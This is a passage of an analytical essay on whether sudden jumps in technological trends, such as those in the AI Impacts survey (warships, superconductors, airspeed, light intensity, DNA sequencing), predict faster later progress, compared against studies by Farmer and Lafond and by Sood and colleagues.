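| 1860 | *Warrior* | 6,039 | 77 years | 9 years |

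The hyperbola leaves almost no room for a discontinuity in the last four of the eleven ships, from 1859 onwards, so finding none there means little. It leaves plenty of room in the first seven, but their discontinuities still disappeared.

The history of the ships mostly fits this. AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in the *Ville de Paris*, the *Hibernia* or the *Queen*. The *Duke of Wellington* was the navy's first steam-powered ship of this class, and during the conversion to steam its builders cut the unfinished hull apart and lengthened it by 30 feet. The *Warrior* was one of the first two iron-hulled armoured warships. Wooden ships were by then close to their practical limit, so iron plausibly allowed a real leap in size, whatever the hyperbola implies. The leap also appears in the ships' displacement, the weight of water they push aside, so the old tonnage formula didn't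 create it.

The hyperbola shows that a reasonable choice of curve can remove all eleven discontinuities from the ship-size trend. It doesn't prove that the earlier ships made no jumps, because the researchers chose it after looking at the data and admit that they don't know why ship size would follow one.

Sempere found the same sensitivity in the fastest journeys round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 came 1 year ahead of a straight line through the travel times, but 27.5 years ahead of the trend on a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the time counts equally. The logarithmic scale gives the larger discontinuity, and it makes more sense here because the straight line would soon have predicted negative travel times.

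AI Impacts gives different counts of the discontinuities in warship size. For tonnage, it gives eleven in the study's summary but ten in the main text, above a table that lists eleven. For displacement, it gives six both in the study and on the project's main page, while Grace writes of "eight or eleven" for the two measures. The survey's total of 88 includes eight for displacement, and the two ships missing from the list of six were only 10 and 14 years ahead of the trend. These differences don't affect the 14 matches, since one discontinuity is enough for a trend to match, but they show how many discontinuities lie close to the threshold.

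### What a bend cannot explain

The formula also gives the largest discontinuity that a bend alone can produce. If a discontinuity is far larger than t(r − 1), with r estimated from later progress, then most of it must be a jump. The estimate of r must exclude the first reading after the change, because otherwise any jump could be mistaken for a brief period of very fast progress.

For superconductors, where progress became about 14 times faster, a one-year gap between measurements accounts for only about 13 years of the 140-year jump. Nuclear weapons came about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives, three years after the previous record. Faster progress alone could explain that only if the rate had risen more than two thousandfold. So the method did not create all the large discontinuities in the survey, and in superconductors a real jump came with faster progress.

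AI Impacts' judgement of robustness also helps by removing many weak cases. Of the eleven discontinuities in warship tonnage, only the *Warrior* remained. But a bend can depart from an established trend as clearly as a jump can. In the worked example, the first new reading is 45 years ahead of the trend after a century of perfectly steady progress, so it would easily count as robust. Grace's 14 matches also include discontinuities that were not robust, so the judgement did not filter that count.

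The near-perfect match is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. When the next reading comes five years after a bend, any tripling of the rate is counted as a discontinuity, and most changes that look sharp on a long graph are probably at least that big. The method would give roughly fourteen matches out of fifteen even if no trend had ever jumped at the moment its rate changed.

The published totals don't show how many of the 14 are bends of this kind. To find out, a researcher would need to know which trends they are, when each rate changed, how long after that the next observation came, and how fast progress was after that observation. Grace suspected that many were bends, writing that "the more basic thing going on" was often a change in the growth rate, with the discontinuity as its beginning.

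Her advice to forecasters could still be right in those cases, because a discontinuity that is really a bend does mean faster progress. The discontinuity is then the first measurement of the new rate rather than a separate event that predicts it. In the worked example, a forecaster in year 105 sees a value of 150 where the old trend predicted 105, and can't yet tell a bend from a jump. Five years later, the value will be about 200 if it was a bend and about 155 if it was a jump.

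## What followed individual jumps

In the worked example, a forecaster had to wait five years to learn whether a surprising reading was a jump or a bend. For historical technologies, the later readings already exist, in some cases covering centuries. The table follows eight technologies from the AI Impacts survey, plus the cost of DNA sequencing.

Where the data allow, the rate after each jump is measured from the jump's own reading. Some of AI Impacts' published rates are measured from the reading before, so they include the jump itself and are higher. The fifth column shows how much of the jump a bend in the trend could explain by itself.

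| Technology and date of jump | Size of jump in years | Rate before | Rate after | Years that t(r − 1) would explain | How long the faster rate lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity, 1943 | about 1,000 | 0.4% a year | 76% a year | about 1,000 | 65 years on average, but with a 17-year wait at the start |
| Book production, 1500 | 180 | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years | 70 to 140 | 300 years on average, but mostly the first century |
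| Tallest structure, about 2650 BC | about 9,000 | 0.015% a year | 0.9% a year | possibly all | about a century |
| Superconductors, 1987 | 140 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 13 | 6 years |
| Airspeed, 1956 | 19 | 16 mph a year | 103 mph a year | 3 | 9 years |
| DNA sequencing cost, 2008 | 2 | falling 35% a year | falling 78% a year | under 1 | 4 years |
| Land speed, 1964 | 12 | 1.8 mph a year | 150 mph a year | under 1 | 13 months |
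| Ship size (*Great Eastern*), 1858 | about 400 | 0.4% a year | none | 0 | no new record for 41 to 55 years |
| Altitude (Paris Gun), 1918 | 227 | 110 metres a year | none | 0 | no new record for 24 years |

### Light and books

Maximum light intensity is the survey's best example of a long period of faster progress. In 1943, scientists on the Manhattan Project needed very bright, short flashes to photograph explosions, so they packed argon gas around high explosive. The shock heated the gas to around 25,000 kelvin, and the flash was about 45 times as intense as the best mercury arc lamp of 1936. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* puts the flash about 1,000 years ahead of a trend that begins with a burning glass in 424 BC.

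For the 65 years after 1943, AI Impacts' page gives a growth rate of 190 percent a year, while Grace gives 90 percent. Growth of 190 percent a year would have produced a rise of about 30 orders of magnitude, but the same page puts the best lasers only 16 orders of magnitude above the argon flash. Somebody probably misread a yearly multiple of 1.9, which is 90 percent growth, as 190 percent growth. A rise of 16 orders of magnitude in 65 years works out at 76 percent a year, and Grace's slightly higher figure may include the 1943 jump itself.

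The argon flash came seven years after the arc lamp and was 45 times as intense. Growth of 76 percent a year would multiply intensity by about 53 over seven years. So if the faster rate had begun in 1936, it would have produced roughly the whole thousand-year discontinuity without a jump. Grace did not judge the discontinuity robust, though her reason was the poor quality of the earlier trend.

Argon flashes also had little to do with the later progress. AI Impacts found not much improvement over the next 60 years in light sources that shine because they are hot. It describes nothing brighter than the argon flash until 17 years later, when the first laser, in 1960, began a period of fast progress. Lasers produce light by a different mechanism.

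The progress that followed was fastest at the start. The record intensity doubled about every four months during the first fifteen years of lasers, and about once a year on average over their first five decades. Growth has slowed further since. In 2021 physicists at South Korea's Center for Relativistic Laser Science reported an intensity of about 10²³ watts per square centimetre, roughly five times the record of 2008. The record therefore grew by about 14 percent a year over that period, still some thirty times the rate before 1943.

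Printing is the other case that covers a long period. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020), the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. The figure for 1500, the first to include printed books, was 180 years ahead of the old trend. The next figure, for 1550, was another 138 years ahead.

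A bend explains a good part of the first leap. European printers began to use movable type around 1450, so output had about 50 years of faster growth before the reading for 1500. With a slope ratio of 2.4, that accounts for about 70 of the 180 years. If growth had already sped up soon after the previous reading, for 1400, a bend would account for about 140.

The change in the growth rate is uncertain, because the estimation method changes at the same point as the trend. The historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample of known copies, with many corrections for gaps in time and place. For printed books, they multiplied the number of titles in library catalogues by a rough average print run. AI Impacts trusts the manuscript figures much less than the figures for printed books, and warns that the real change may have been larger or smaller.

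The fast growth in books also faded. Buringh and van Zanden estimate that printed output rose from about 79 million copies in 1501–1550 to about 629 million in 1751–1800. It therefore doubled every 84 years, only about a quarter faster than manuscript output had grown. Most of the acceleration came in the first hundred years of printing, and a doubling time of 43 years overstates growth in the two and a half centuries that followed.

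### Bursts that ended

The 1987 superconductor is the strongest candidate for a real jump followed by faster progress, because a shift to a faster trend explains little of how far it was above the earlier trend. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record temperature rises from 35 to 93 kelvin in a year.

Most of the further progress came within about a year. The record rose from 93 kelvin in 1987 to around 125 kelvin by 1988, then more slowly to 133 kelvin by 1993, where it stayed for 33 years. James (2026), in *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*, reports that physicists at the University of Houston have now reached 151 kelvin. They squeezed the 1993 material between diamonds and released the pressure quickly, which trapped a state that normally exists only under pressure. Power Systems Design names the senior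 researcher as Ching-Wu Chu, who also helped to discover the 93-kelvin material.

These figures are for normal atmospheric pressure, and the history looks quite different if higher pressures are included. In 2019 physicists reported that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen superconducts at about 250 kelvin under more than a million atmospheres. That is an average rise of nearly 5 kelvin a year from the 93 kelvin reached in 1987, so on this measure the faster rate lasted for three decades. The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about what followed the jump. Someone who wants to build a power cable will care about the record at normal pressure, while a physicist may well care about the record at any pressure.

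Either way, the record has stayed above the old trend. At 0.41 kelvin a year, that trend would have reached about 51 kelvin by 2026 and would not reach the 1993 record until the 2220s.

#### Aircraft and jet cars

Airspeed had a smaller jump and a longer burst of progress. On 10 March 1956 Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, at 1,132 miles per hour. This beat the old record by 310 miles per hour, or 37 percent, a margin that Flight's *Speed Record* (1956) called "breath-taking". The old record had been set less than seven months earlier, on 20 August 1955, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive.

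AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) counts the Fairey Delta 2's 1956 record as a jump equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and reports that the rate rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. But the second rate appears to include the jump itself. An American YF-12A took the record to 2,070 miles per hour in May 1965, and the average is 129 a year only if the count starts from the record before the Fairey Delta 2, set in August 1955. From the Fairey Delta 2's record to the YF-12A's, the rate was about 103 miles per hour a year. The later rate is then 6.5 times the earlier one instead of 8 times, and a change to the faster rate would explain about 3 of the jump's 19 years.

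Progress nearly stopped after 1965. An SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 miles per hour in July 1976, a gain of 11 miles per hour a year, and nobody has beaten it in the fifty years since. (Rocket planes have flown much faster, but a larger aircraft carried them into the air, and the record requires a plane to take off under its own power.)

The airspeed record has not risen since 1976, when it was about 66 years ahead of the trend up to 1955. If that trend had continued at 16 miles per hour a year, it would now be at about 1,950 miles per hour. The record is therefore only about 15 years ahead of the trend, a smaller lead than it had after Twiss's flight.

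Jet cars had the shortest burst of rapid progress. In 1963 Craig Breedlove's jet car broke a record that had stood for 16 years, but its speed of 407 miles per hour was only 13 faster than that of the piston-engined car of 1947. Half-brothers Walt and Art Arfons then built rival jet cars, which reached 413 and 434 miles per hour in October 1964 (Michigan Public, 2024). At the old rate of 1.8 miles per hour a year, that 21 mile-per-hour increase would have taken 12 years, but it took a few days because both cars were ready at the same time.

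A history by the Lyncean Group counts ten new land speed records in two and a half years, ending with Breedlove's 601 miles per hour on 15 November 1965. The new rate, measured from the 434 miles per hour record, was about 150 miles per hour a year, slightly below the figure AI Impacts published. It lasted 13 months.

Later record cars reached 622 miles per hour in 1970, 633 in 1983 and 763 in 1997, a gain of about 5 miles per hour a year. The record has stood since then. Between 1898, when the first official record was set at 39 miles per hour, and 1963, the average gain was 5.7 miles per hour a year. In late 1965 the jet cars were some 30 years ahead of a straight line continued at that rate. The line has since caught up, and would now be at about 768 miles per hour, slightly above the current record.

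#### Pyramids and skyscrapers

Record structure heights grew by roughly 0.015 percent a year before the Egyptian pyramids and by about 0.9 percent a year between Djoser's pyramid and the Great Pyramid. AI Impacts calculates the jump at Djoser's pyramid as about 9,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the previous record in its data is 1,350 years older. The data can't rule out that heights began growing at the later rate less than two centuries before Djoser's pyramid and that the monuments built in between have vanished. In that case, the whole apparent jump would reflect faster growth rather than a sudden increase.

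Another jump in the same trend was followed by faster growth, but only after 41 years. The Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889, nearly twice the height of anything before it, and nobody built higher until the Chrysler Building in 1930. Over the next eighty years the record rose by an average of more than 6 metres a year, up to the 829.8 metres of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, still the tallest finished structure. In 1920 the Eiffel Tower would have looked like a jump with no progress after it, but by 2010 it looked like the start of the fastest growth in the history of tall structures.

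#### DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing has official figures several times a year, which most of the survey's trends lack. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funded. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, or 35 percent a year. From January 2008, the institute's figures are for a new generation of machines, which read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. The cost in that month was $3.1 million.

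By AI Impacts' measure, this barely counts as a jump. The cost fell from $7.1 million to $3.1 million in three months, which would have taken two years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is less than two years. The cost then fell by about 78 percent a year, to $7,700 in January 2012. By then it was nearly 12 years ahead of the old trend, though no single reading would have met the ten-year threshold. Someone who had recorded the cost only in 2007 and 2012 would have found a discontinuity of more than ten years.

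After 2012 the cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 23 percent a year, slower than before the new machines arrived. In 2022, when the institute's series ends, the cost was about $500. That was 8 years ahead of the old trend, down from 12. Manufacturers have since advertised prices of around $100 per genome, but these don't measure the same thing as the institute's figures.

### Two jumps with little behind them

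The *Great Eastern* was a financial failure. According to AI Impacts, its first voyage to America took in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000. Its owners sold it in 1864 after years of losses, and it later laid the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866.

No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length until the *Oceanic* in 1899, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern (1858); Passenger/cargo vessel; Cableship*. The *Great Eastern*'s tonnage record stood until the *Celtic* passed it in 1901, and its passenger capacity record stood until the *Imperator* passed it in 1913. In a series that tracks only records, the rate of progress after the jump is therefore zero for 41 to 55 years, depending on the measure.

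A record series doesn't show how ordinary ships grew between records. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the *Great Britain* of 1845 at 3,270 gross tons, the *City of Paris* of 1889 at 10,499 and the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* of 1897 at 14,349. Size grew steadily by nearly 3 percent a year, with no sign that the *Great Eastern* sped it up. The figure is approximate because the list is a selection of famous ships.

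The *Great Eastern*'s size may also have a simpler explanation, which is that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was continuing the trend of his own earlier ships. He had designed the *Great Western*, of 1,340 tons, in 1838, and then the *Great Britain*, and the tonnage grew by nearly 14 percent a year between the two. At that rate his next ship would have measured about 17,000 tons in 1858, and the *Great Eastern* measured 18,915. Two ships are weak evidence of a trend, however, and the rest of the industry did not follow him at the time. Shipbuilders did eventually exceed that size, and today's largest cruise ships measure about 250,000 gross tons.

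The Paris Gun was a German cannon that shelled Paris from about 75 miles away in the First World War. Its shells rose to about 42 kilometres, which AI Impacts counts as 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. Grace gives the previous record as about one mile. That must be a mistake, because AI Impacts' table lists a balloon that rose more than four miles in 1803, and the 227-year figure fits a previous record of about 17 kilometres, set by an earlier gun.

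The gun achieved little as a weapon for its cost. *Paris Gun*, in the Encyclopedia Astronautica, reports that three guns fired 351 shells in five months and killed 256 people. The gun's altitude record stood until a German V-2 rocket beat it on 3 October 1942.

The V-2 was then another 120 years ahead of the trend. Within fifteen years the Americans had fired small pellets fast enough to escape Earth's gravity, and the Voyager 1 spacecraft is now about 26 billion kilometres away. Altitude records did rise extraordinarily after 1918, but that progress came a generation later, from rockets, and nobody could have used the gun to predict when it would come.

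### The first ten years and the next ten

Faster progress followed seven of the nine jumps in some form. This count overstates how well jumps predict progress, because it includes light intensity, where the faster progress took 17 years to arrive. Forecasters need to know what happened within a fixed period, so the next table divides the rate of progress in the first and second ten years after each jump by the rate before it. A value of 1 means the rate did not change. Books and pyramids are missing because their data points are too far apart.

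| Jump | First ten years, as a multiple of the old rate | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Superconductors, 1987 | 10 | 0 |
| Land speed, 1964 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Airspeed, 1956 | 6 | 0 |
| DNA sequencing cost, 2008 | 1.8 | about 0.4 (to 2022) |
| Light intensity, 1943 | 0 | very high, because of lasers |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 0 | 0 |

In four of the seven cases, progress over the first ten years was faster than before the jump, and in three of those it was at least six times as fast. In the second ten years, progress in all four was slower than before the jump. The figure for airspeed is zero because the SR-71's record fell four months outside the period, but including that record would still give a figure below 1.

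In these cases, a forecaster would have been right to expect fast progress for a few more years, but badly wrong to extend the new rate for twenty. In late 1965, the new rate for jet cars implied a record of about 3,600 miles per hour by 1985. The actual record in 1985 was 633. Extending the old rate of 1.8 miles per hour a year from the 1965 record of 601 gives 637.

The gains from the jumps lasted through the halts. Superconductors, for example, stayed far above their old trend even while they weren't improving. A forecaster who started from the higher level but assumed the old rate of progress would have guessed too low at first, but after ten or twenty years would usually have been closer than one who assumed the new rate would continue.

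These cases can't show how often technologies improve faster after a jump, so four faster decades out of seven is not an estimate of the chance that a new technology will do so. The survey favoured dramatic cases, and DNA sequencing was included because its fall in cost is famous. AI Impacts also published rates before and after a jump mainly where it had noticed a marked change, so technologies that jumped and then returned to their old rate are the least likely to appear. None of the nine did exactly that, although it is the simplest thing that could follow a jump.

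The cases are also not fully independent, since jet engines powered both the Fairey Delta 2 and the record cars of the 1960s. The histories also don't include times without a recent jump for comparison, although fast progress can begin at such times. In 1959, for example, light intensity had not jumped for sixteen years but was about to enter its fastest period of progress.

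## Larger studies of technological change

Unlike histories of famous jumps, larger studies follow many technologies year by year, including ones that never jumped, so progress with and without a jump can be compared. Most suggest that an unexpectedly large improvement permanently raises the level of a trend but does little to predict its later pace. However, few of the improvements in these studies were as large as AI Impacts' discontinuities.

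### Costs as a random walk

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. Farmer and Lafond took whatever series they could find, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, such as nuclear power and crude oil. Chemicals, plastics and metals made up 39 of the remaining 53. Most of the series cover only 10 to 25 years.

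Their model describes the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by:

change in log cost = μ + v(this year) + θ·v(last year)

Here μ is the drift, the technology's constant yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. The shock v is a new random draw each year from a normal distribution. The carry-over θ is the fraction of last year's shock that is added to this year's change.

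This model is a random walk with drift. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the cost does not tend to return to a fixed line. The usual alternative fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats every departure from it as temporary. Under that model, progress should slow after a jump until the cost is back on the line. In a random walk, the gain stays and progress resumes at its old pace. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

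To estimate the drift, they take the average yearly change over some number of past years, m. The changes in between cancel out, so only the first and last values matter:

estimated drift = (latest log cost − log cost m years earlier) ÷ m

### What one surprise does

Suppose the logarithm of a cost has fallen by exactly 0.10 a year for twenty years, so the cost has fallen by about 9.5 percent a year and is now 100. In year 21, a shock of −0.40 adds to the usual drift, so the logarithm falls by 0.50 and the cost drops to 61. No more shocks follow. The table shows the later cost if none of the shock carries over, and for the two values of θ that Farmer and Lafond estimated.

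| Year | Old trend | No carry-over | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 21 | 90 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 22 | 82 | 55 | 50 | 43 |
| 23 | 74 | 50 | 45 | 39 |
| 31 | 33 | 22 | 20 | 17 |

From year 22 onwards, the cost stays at 67, 61 or 52 percent of the old trend, depending on the carry-over. The surprise has permanently lowered the cost level, but the true drift is still −0.10.

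A forecaster in year 21 doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it again. Nineteen of the last twenty changes were −0.10 and one was −0.50, so the estimate moves from −0.10 to −0.12, and the expected fall rises from 9.5 to 11.3 percent a year. A surprise moves the estimated drift by its size divided by m, the number of yearly changes used. With only five, the same shock would have moved the estimate to −0.18. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes and a typical shock of 0.15, so one such shock would move the estimate by less than half a percentage point a year.

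With the new estimate of −0.12, the forecaster expects a cost of 18 in year 31, close to the 17 to 22 in the table. Someone who expected the logarithm to keep falling by 0.50 a year, as it did in the surprising year, would predict a cost of 0.4.

In this model, a surprise affects later progress only through the carry-over, so a jump predicts just one more year of unusually fast progress. In the example, the carry-over makes the fall in year 22 two to three and a half times as fast as usual, and the old pace returns in year 23.

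Even that may overstate the effect. Farmer and Lafond got θ = 0.25 by averaging estimates from the separate series. They point out that many of their yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging can create a carry-over where none exists. Yearly averages of a pure random walk would give a θ of about 0.27, so averaging alone could account for the whole 0.25. They chose the higher value, 0.63, because it reproduced the size of their forecasting errors. Those errors include the effects of structural breaks (dates when the level or slope of a series changes), so some of the 0.63 may come from changes in drift that the model leaves out. Accounting for the carry-over improved their forecasts by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

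### Does the drift stay constant?

The evidence against Grace's remark comes from how accurate the model's forecasts were, since the model itself assumes constant drift. For each past year, Farmer and Lafond used only the data available by then to forecast up to twenty years ahead. Using windows of just five yearly changes, they made 6,391 forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond then varied the number of years of past data used for each forecast. The errors shrank as this window grew from 4 years to 16, by roughly the amount one would expect if the drift never changed. If rates of progress often changed, forecasts based on only the last few years would have done best. The few technologies with enough data for longer windows, up to 35 years, gave similar results. At horizons beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though Farmer and Lafond caution that they had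 much less data there.

This is good evidence that forecasts made in an ordinary year should give the recent past no special weight, but weaker evidence about what follows a jump, because the test pools all starting years. Farmer and Lafond say that their data contain several clear structural breaks, which they did not model, and that breaks are too small and rare to ruin the forecasts overall. Even if a few jumps each began a faster trend, the effect could easily be too small to notice in an average over thousands of forecasts.

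The cost of DNA sequencing fell much faster for four years after new machines arrived in 2008. Farmer and Lafond summarise their thirteen yearly values, beginning in 2001, with a single drift of −0.84, a fall of 57 percent a year. The typical shock is almost as large, at 0.83, so the model represents a change of pace as very noisy progress at a constant pace.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read noise as a change of pace. Suppose a technology has a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.10, which is about average for that drift in Farmer and Lafond's data. Even if the drift never changes, there is about a one in thirteen chance that the measured rate in one decade will be at least double the rate in the previous decade. With a carry-over of 0.63, the chance is about one in seven. If the drift does double, a forecaster needs four to seven years of new data to distinguish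 the change from noise by the usual standard of two standard errors. So if a single technology's measured rate doubles in the decade after a jump, that is weak evidence that the two are connected.

#### Improvement rates for whole fields

Other researchers have summarised progress with one exponential rate per field. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) uses 71 performance measures that Magee and colleagues collected in 28 fields of technology. For piston engines, for example, power per dollar improved by 7.1 percent a year between 1896 and 1971. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016) describes such rates as "reasonably consistent across time", so that a field with a much higher rate will almost always overtake a slower competitor.

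However, a single rate can fit the data well even when the pace has changed considerably. Fit is usually measured by R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for. Suppose a technology's performance grows by 5 percent a year for 25 years and by 10 percent a year for the next 25. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance over all fifty years still has an R² of 0.97. If the rate triples halfway, R² is still 0.94. The piston engine data have an R² of 0.79, so their pace could have changed considerably. To find such changes, a researcher would have to compare the single line with one that is allowed to bend.

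At least some rates of progress change over long periods. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over such periods, and they suggest that Moore's law, in the broad sense of steady exponential progress, may hold only for fifty years or less. Most of their own data series are much shorter.

Steady progress may also depend on steady growth in production. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output, the number of units ever made, doubles. If that percentage is 20 and total output doubles every five years, the cost falls by 4.4 percent a year. If total output starts to double every two and a half years, the cost falls by 8.5 percent a year, even without a jump in the technology. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later study of the same forecasting problem, shows why Wright's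 law is hard to tell apart from a constant drift. Total output is much smoother than yearly output, so its growth often looks exponential, and the two laws then give similar forecasts. Their forecasts differ when the growth of total output varies a lot. After a jump, a surge in production may therefore be a better sign of faster progress than the jump itself.

### Steps and waits

Unlike a random walk, which moves a little every year, the best product on the market often doesn't improve from one year to the next. Sood and Tellis reported in 2005 that the technologies they studied had long flat periods broken by large steps, rather than the smooth S-shaped curve that the textbook account predicted. With two statisticians, they later turned this pattern into a forecasting model and tested whether a large step helps predict the next one.

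Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, followed 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They had 804 yearly observations, a few from technologies more than a century old. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured by the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt or dots per square inch. They counted any improvement as a step, so most steps would be far too small to be discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense.

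Their model has one equation for the size of the next step and another for the wait before it. A technology's long-run pace is its typical step divided by its typical wait. These are some of their estimates, with the steps converted from logarithms into multiples:

| Technology | Introduced | Typical step | Typical wait | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1879 | 1.12 times | 19.7 years | 0.6% |
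| LED lamps | 1965 | 1.4 times | 3.6 years | 10% |
| Magnetic memory | 1937 | 1.4 times | 1.3 years | 32% |
| Optical memory | 1982 | 3.6 times | 10.8 years | 13% |
| Inkjet printers | 1975 | 2.5 times | 2.2 years | 52% |

Optical memory improved in much bigger steps than magnetic memory but progressed less than half as fast because its steps were so far apart. Someone who judged the two by their latest step would have wrongly expected optical memory to progress faster.

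If a large step led to faster progress, the next step would be larger or would come sooner. Sood and colleagues found that each one-unit increase in the size of a step, on their model's scale, was followed by a step about 2 percent larger. This effect was statistically significant but tiny, and they found no significant effect on the time between steps. Their result is the closest one here to a direct test of Grace's remark, and it provides very little support for it.

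The test compares each step with what is normal for that technology, which a forecaster may not know. Across the 25 technologies, those with larger steps tended to have shorter waits (correlation −0.32). A large first step in an unfamiliar technology is therefore some evidence that the technology is a fast one, although the case of optical memory is a reason not to rely on this. After twenty steps, another large one adds little evidence, just as one surprise barely changes a drift estimated from twenty years of data.

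To test their forecasts, the researchers held back the last five years of data for each technology. Their model had a median error of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for an exponential curve. Assuming no improvement gave an error of 0.24, so over five years that assumption was more accurate than extending the exponential trend. When the researchers added information such as the number of competing technologies, the errors fell to 0.13 for their model and 0.30 for the exponential curve.

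These results apply to the best product on sale, which can stay the same while the technology improves steadily in laboratories. The researchers also assumed that no small improvements happened between the steps they recorded. They did not examine the largest steps separately from the hundreds of ordinary product launches, so they could have missed a rare kind of leap that does begin a period of faster progress.

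### Breakthroughs and competing designs

Research on whole industries gives the best support for the claim that sudden jumps predict faster progress, but this depends on how one reads a single result. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, who study organisations, defined a "technological discontinuity" as an advance so great that no improvement in scale, efficiency or design could keep the older technology competitive. They did not express the size of these advances in years of past progress.

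*Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a 1986 paper, covered American airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. According to AcaWiki's summary, it distinguished breakthroughs that build on existing firms' skills from those that make the skills obsolete. It predicted that skill-destroying breakthroughs would bring many new firms into an industry, while the others would mean fewer new firms and strengthen those already there. The data supported these predictions, although the airlines had no skill-destroying breakthrough to examine. The results concern which firms enter and leave an industry, not how fast the technology improved after the breakthrough.

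Anderson and Tushman (1990) studied cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. They described a cycle in which a breakthrough begins an "era of ferment", when many designs compete until one becomes the standard, or dominant design. Firms then improve it incrementally until the next breakthrough. The breakthrough design never became the standard, and the standard always performed worse than the best design available at the time.

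They measured technical progress as well as the variety of designs, and found that most of the progress in the three industries came in eras of ferment. This looks like the pattern Grace describes, in which a jump is followed by a spell of fast progress.

*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990) proposes that most of a technology's improvement happens outside the era of incremental change. That improvement could include the breakthrough itself, so the hypothesis could hold even if progress is no faster in the ferment after a breakthrough than it is later. Suppose an industry gains 50 units from the breakthrough, 10 over the next five years of ferment, and 40 over twenty years of incremental change. The breakthrough and ferment together account for 60 percent of the progress, but the industry gained 2 units a year during both the ferment and the incremental change.

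An era's share of total progress also depends on how long the era lasts, and the length varied. Anderson and Tushman predicted that ferment would last longer when the breakthrough destroyed existing skills, and they found that the length did depend on whether the breakthrough built on those skills. Using their result as evidence for Grace would require the yearly rate of improvement before the breakthrough and the yearly rate during the ferment, excluding the breakthrough itself.

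Later reviewers found problems in this line of work. Murmann and Frenken (2006) concluded that researchers had to settle several conceptual and empirical problems before they could determine what causal role dominant designs play in changing the nature of innovation. Verhoeven and colleagues examined 4,407 articles that use words such as "radical", "breakthrough" and "discontinuous", and found that the terms were as ambiguous as they had been two decades earlier. Two studies of discontinuities may therefore describe quite different events, so a count of how many studies "confirm" the link would mean little.

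### Why AI Impacts saw a different pattern

In both the larger studies and the AI Impacts survey, technologies usually keep the gains they make in a jump. The gain is permanent in the random walk, and in the step model performance stays at the new level until the next jump. Superconductors and jet aircraft also kept their gains.

The survey's findings about the pace of progress differ from those of the larger studies. In the survey, sharp changes in the rate of progress nearly always came with a jump. Farmer and Lafond found that assuming a constant drift forecasts costs well, and Sood and colleagues found that the size of one step is almost no help in predicting the wait for the next. The findings differ partly because the survey's method can count a bend in a trend as a discontinuity, and partly because the studies looked at different events.

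Farmer and Lafond's results apply mostly to surprises worth a year or two of progress, and only by extension to the much larger ones in the survey. For a technology with a drift of −0.10, a discontinuity of ten years would mean that the cost fell by two-thirds in a single year. Given the usual amount of noise in their data, that is a surprise of about ten standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the model. When progress is slow, a smaller fall can count as a ten-year discontinuity. The price of aluminium had a drift of only −0.02 and a typical shock of 0.08, so a fall of 20 percent in a year would count as ten years of progress, and ordinary price swings could produce one roughly every 160 years. A discontinuity of that kind would not help predict later progress.

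The studies also differ in what they count as a trend. Farmer and Lafond follow the cost of one technology at a time, and Sood and colleagues fit a separate path to each kind of lamp or printer. Several AI Impacts trends instead track the best result achieved with any technology, so their pace can change when a new technology takes over, as when aircraft replaced ships for crossing the Atlantic. The change can be sharp because technologies improve at very different rates. In the lighting data, LEDs improved more than ten times as fast as incandescent lamps.

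Such a change can happen without a jump. Inkjet printers had the lowest performance in their market when they appeared, and overtook the others through a series of small, frequent steps. When a new technology starts out worse than an old one and gradually overtakes it, the best available performance begins to improve faster at the crossing point but doesn't jump. The lead can also change hands more than once. LCD monitors first passed the older cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001.

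A forecast should therefore depend on whether the jump came from the same technology or a new one. If it came from the same technology, the larger studies support forecasting from the higher level at close to the old pace, with perhaps one more year of faster progress. If a new technology took over, its own past progress, including the years before it took the lead, is a better guide than the old pace, which describes a technology that no longer sets the record.

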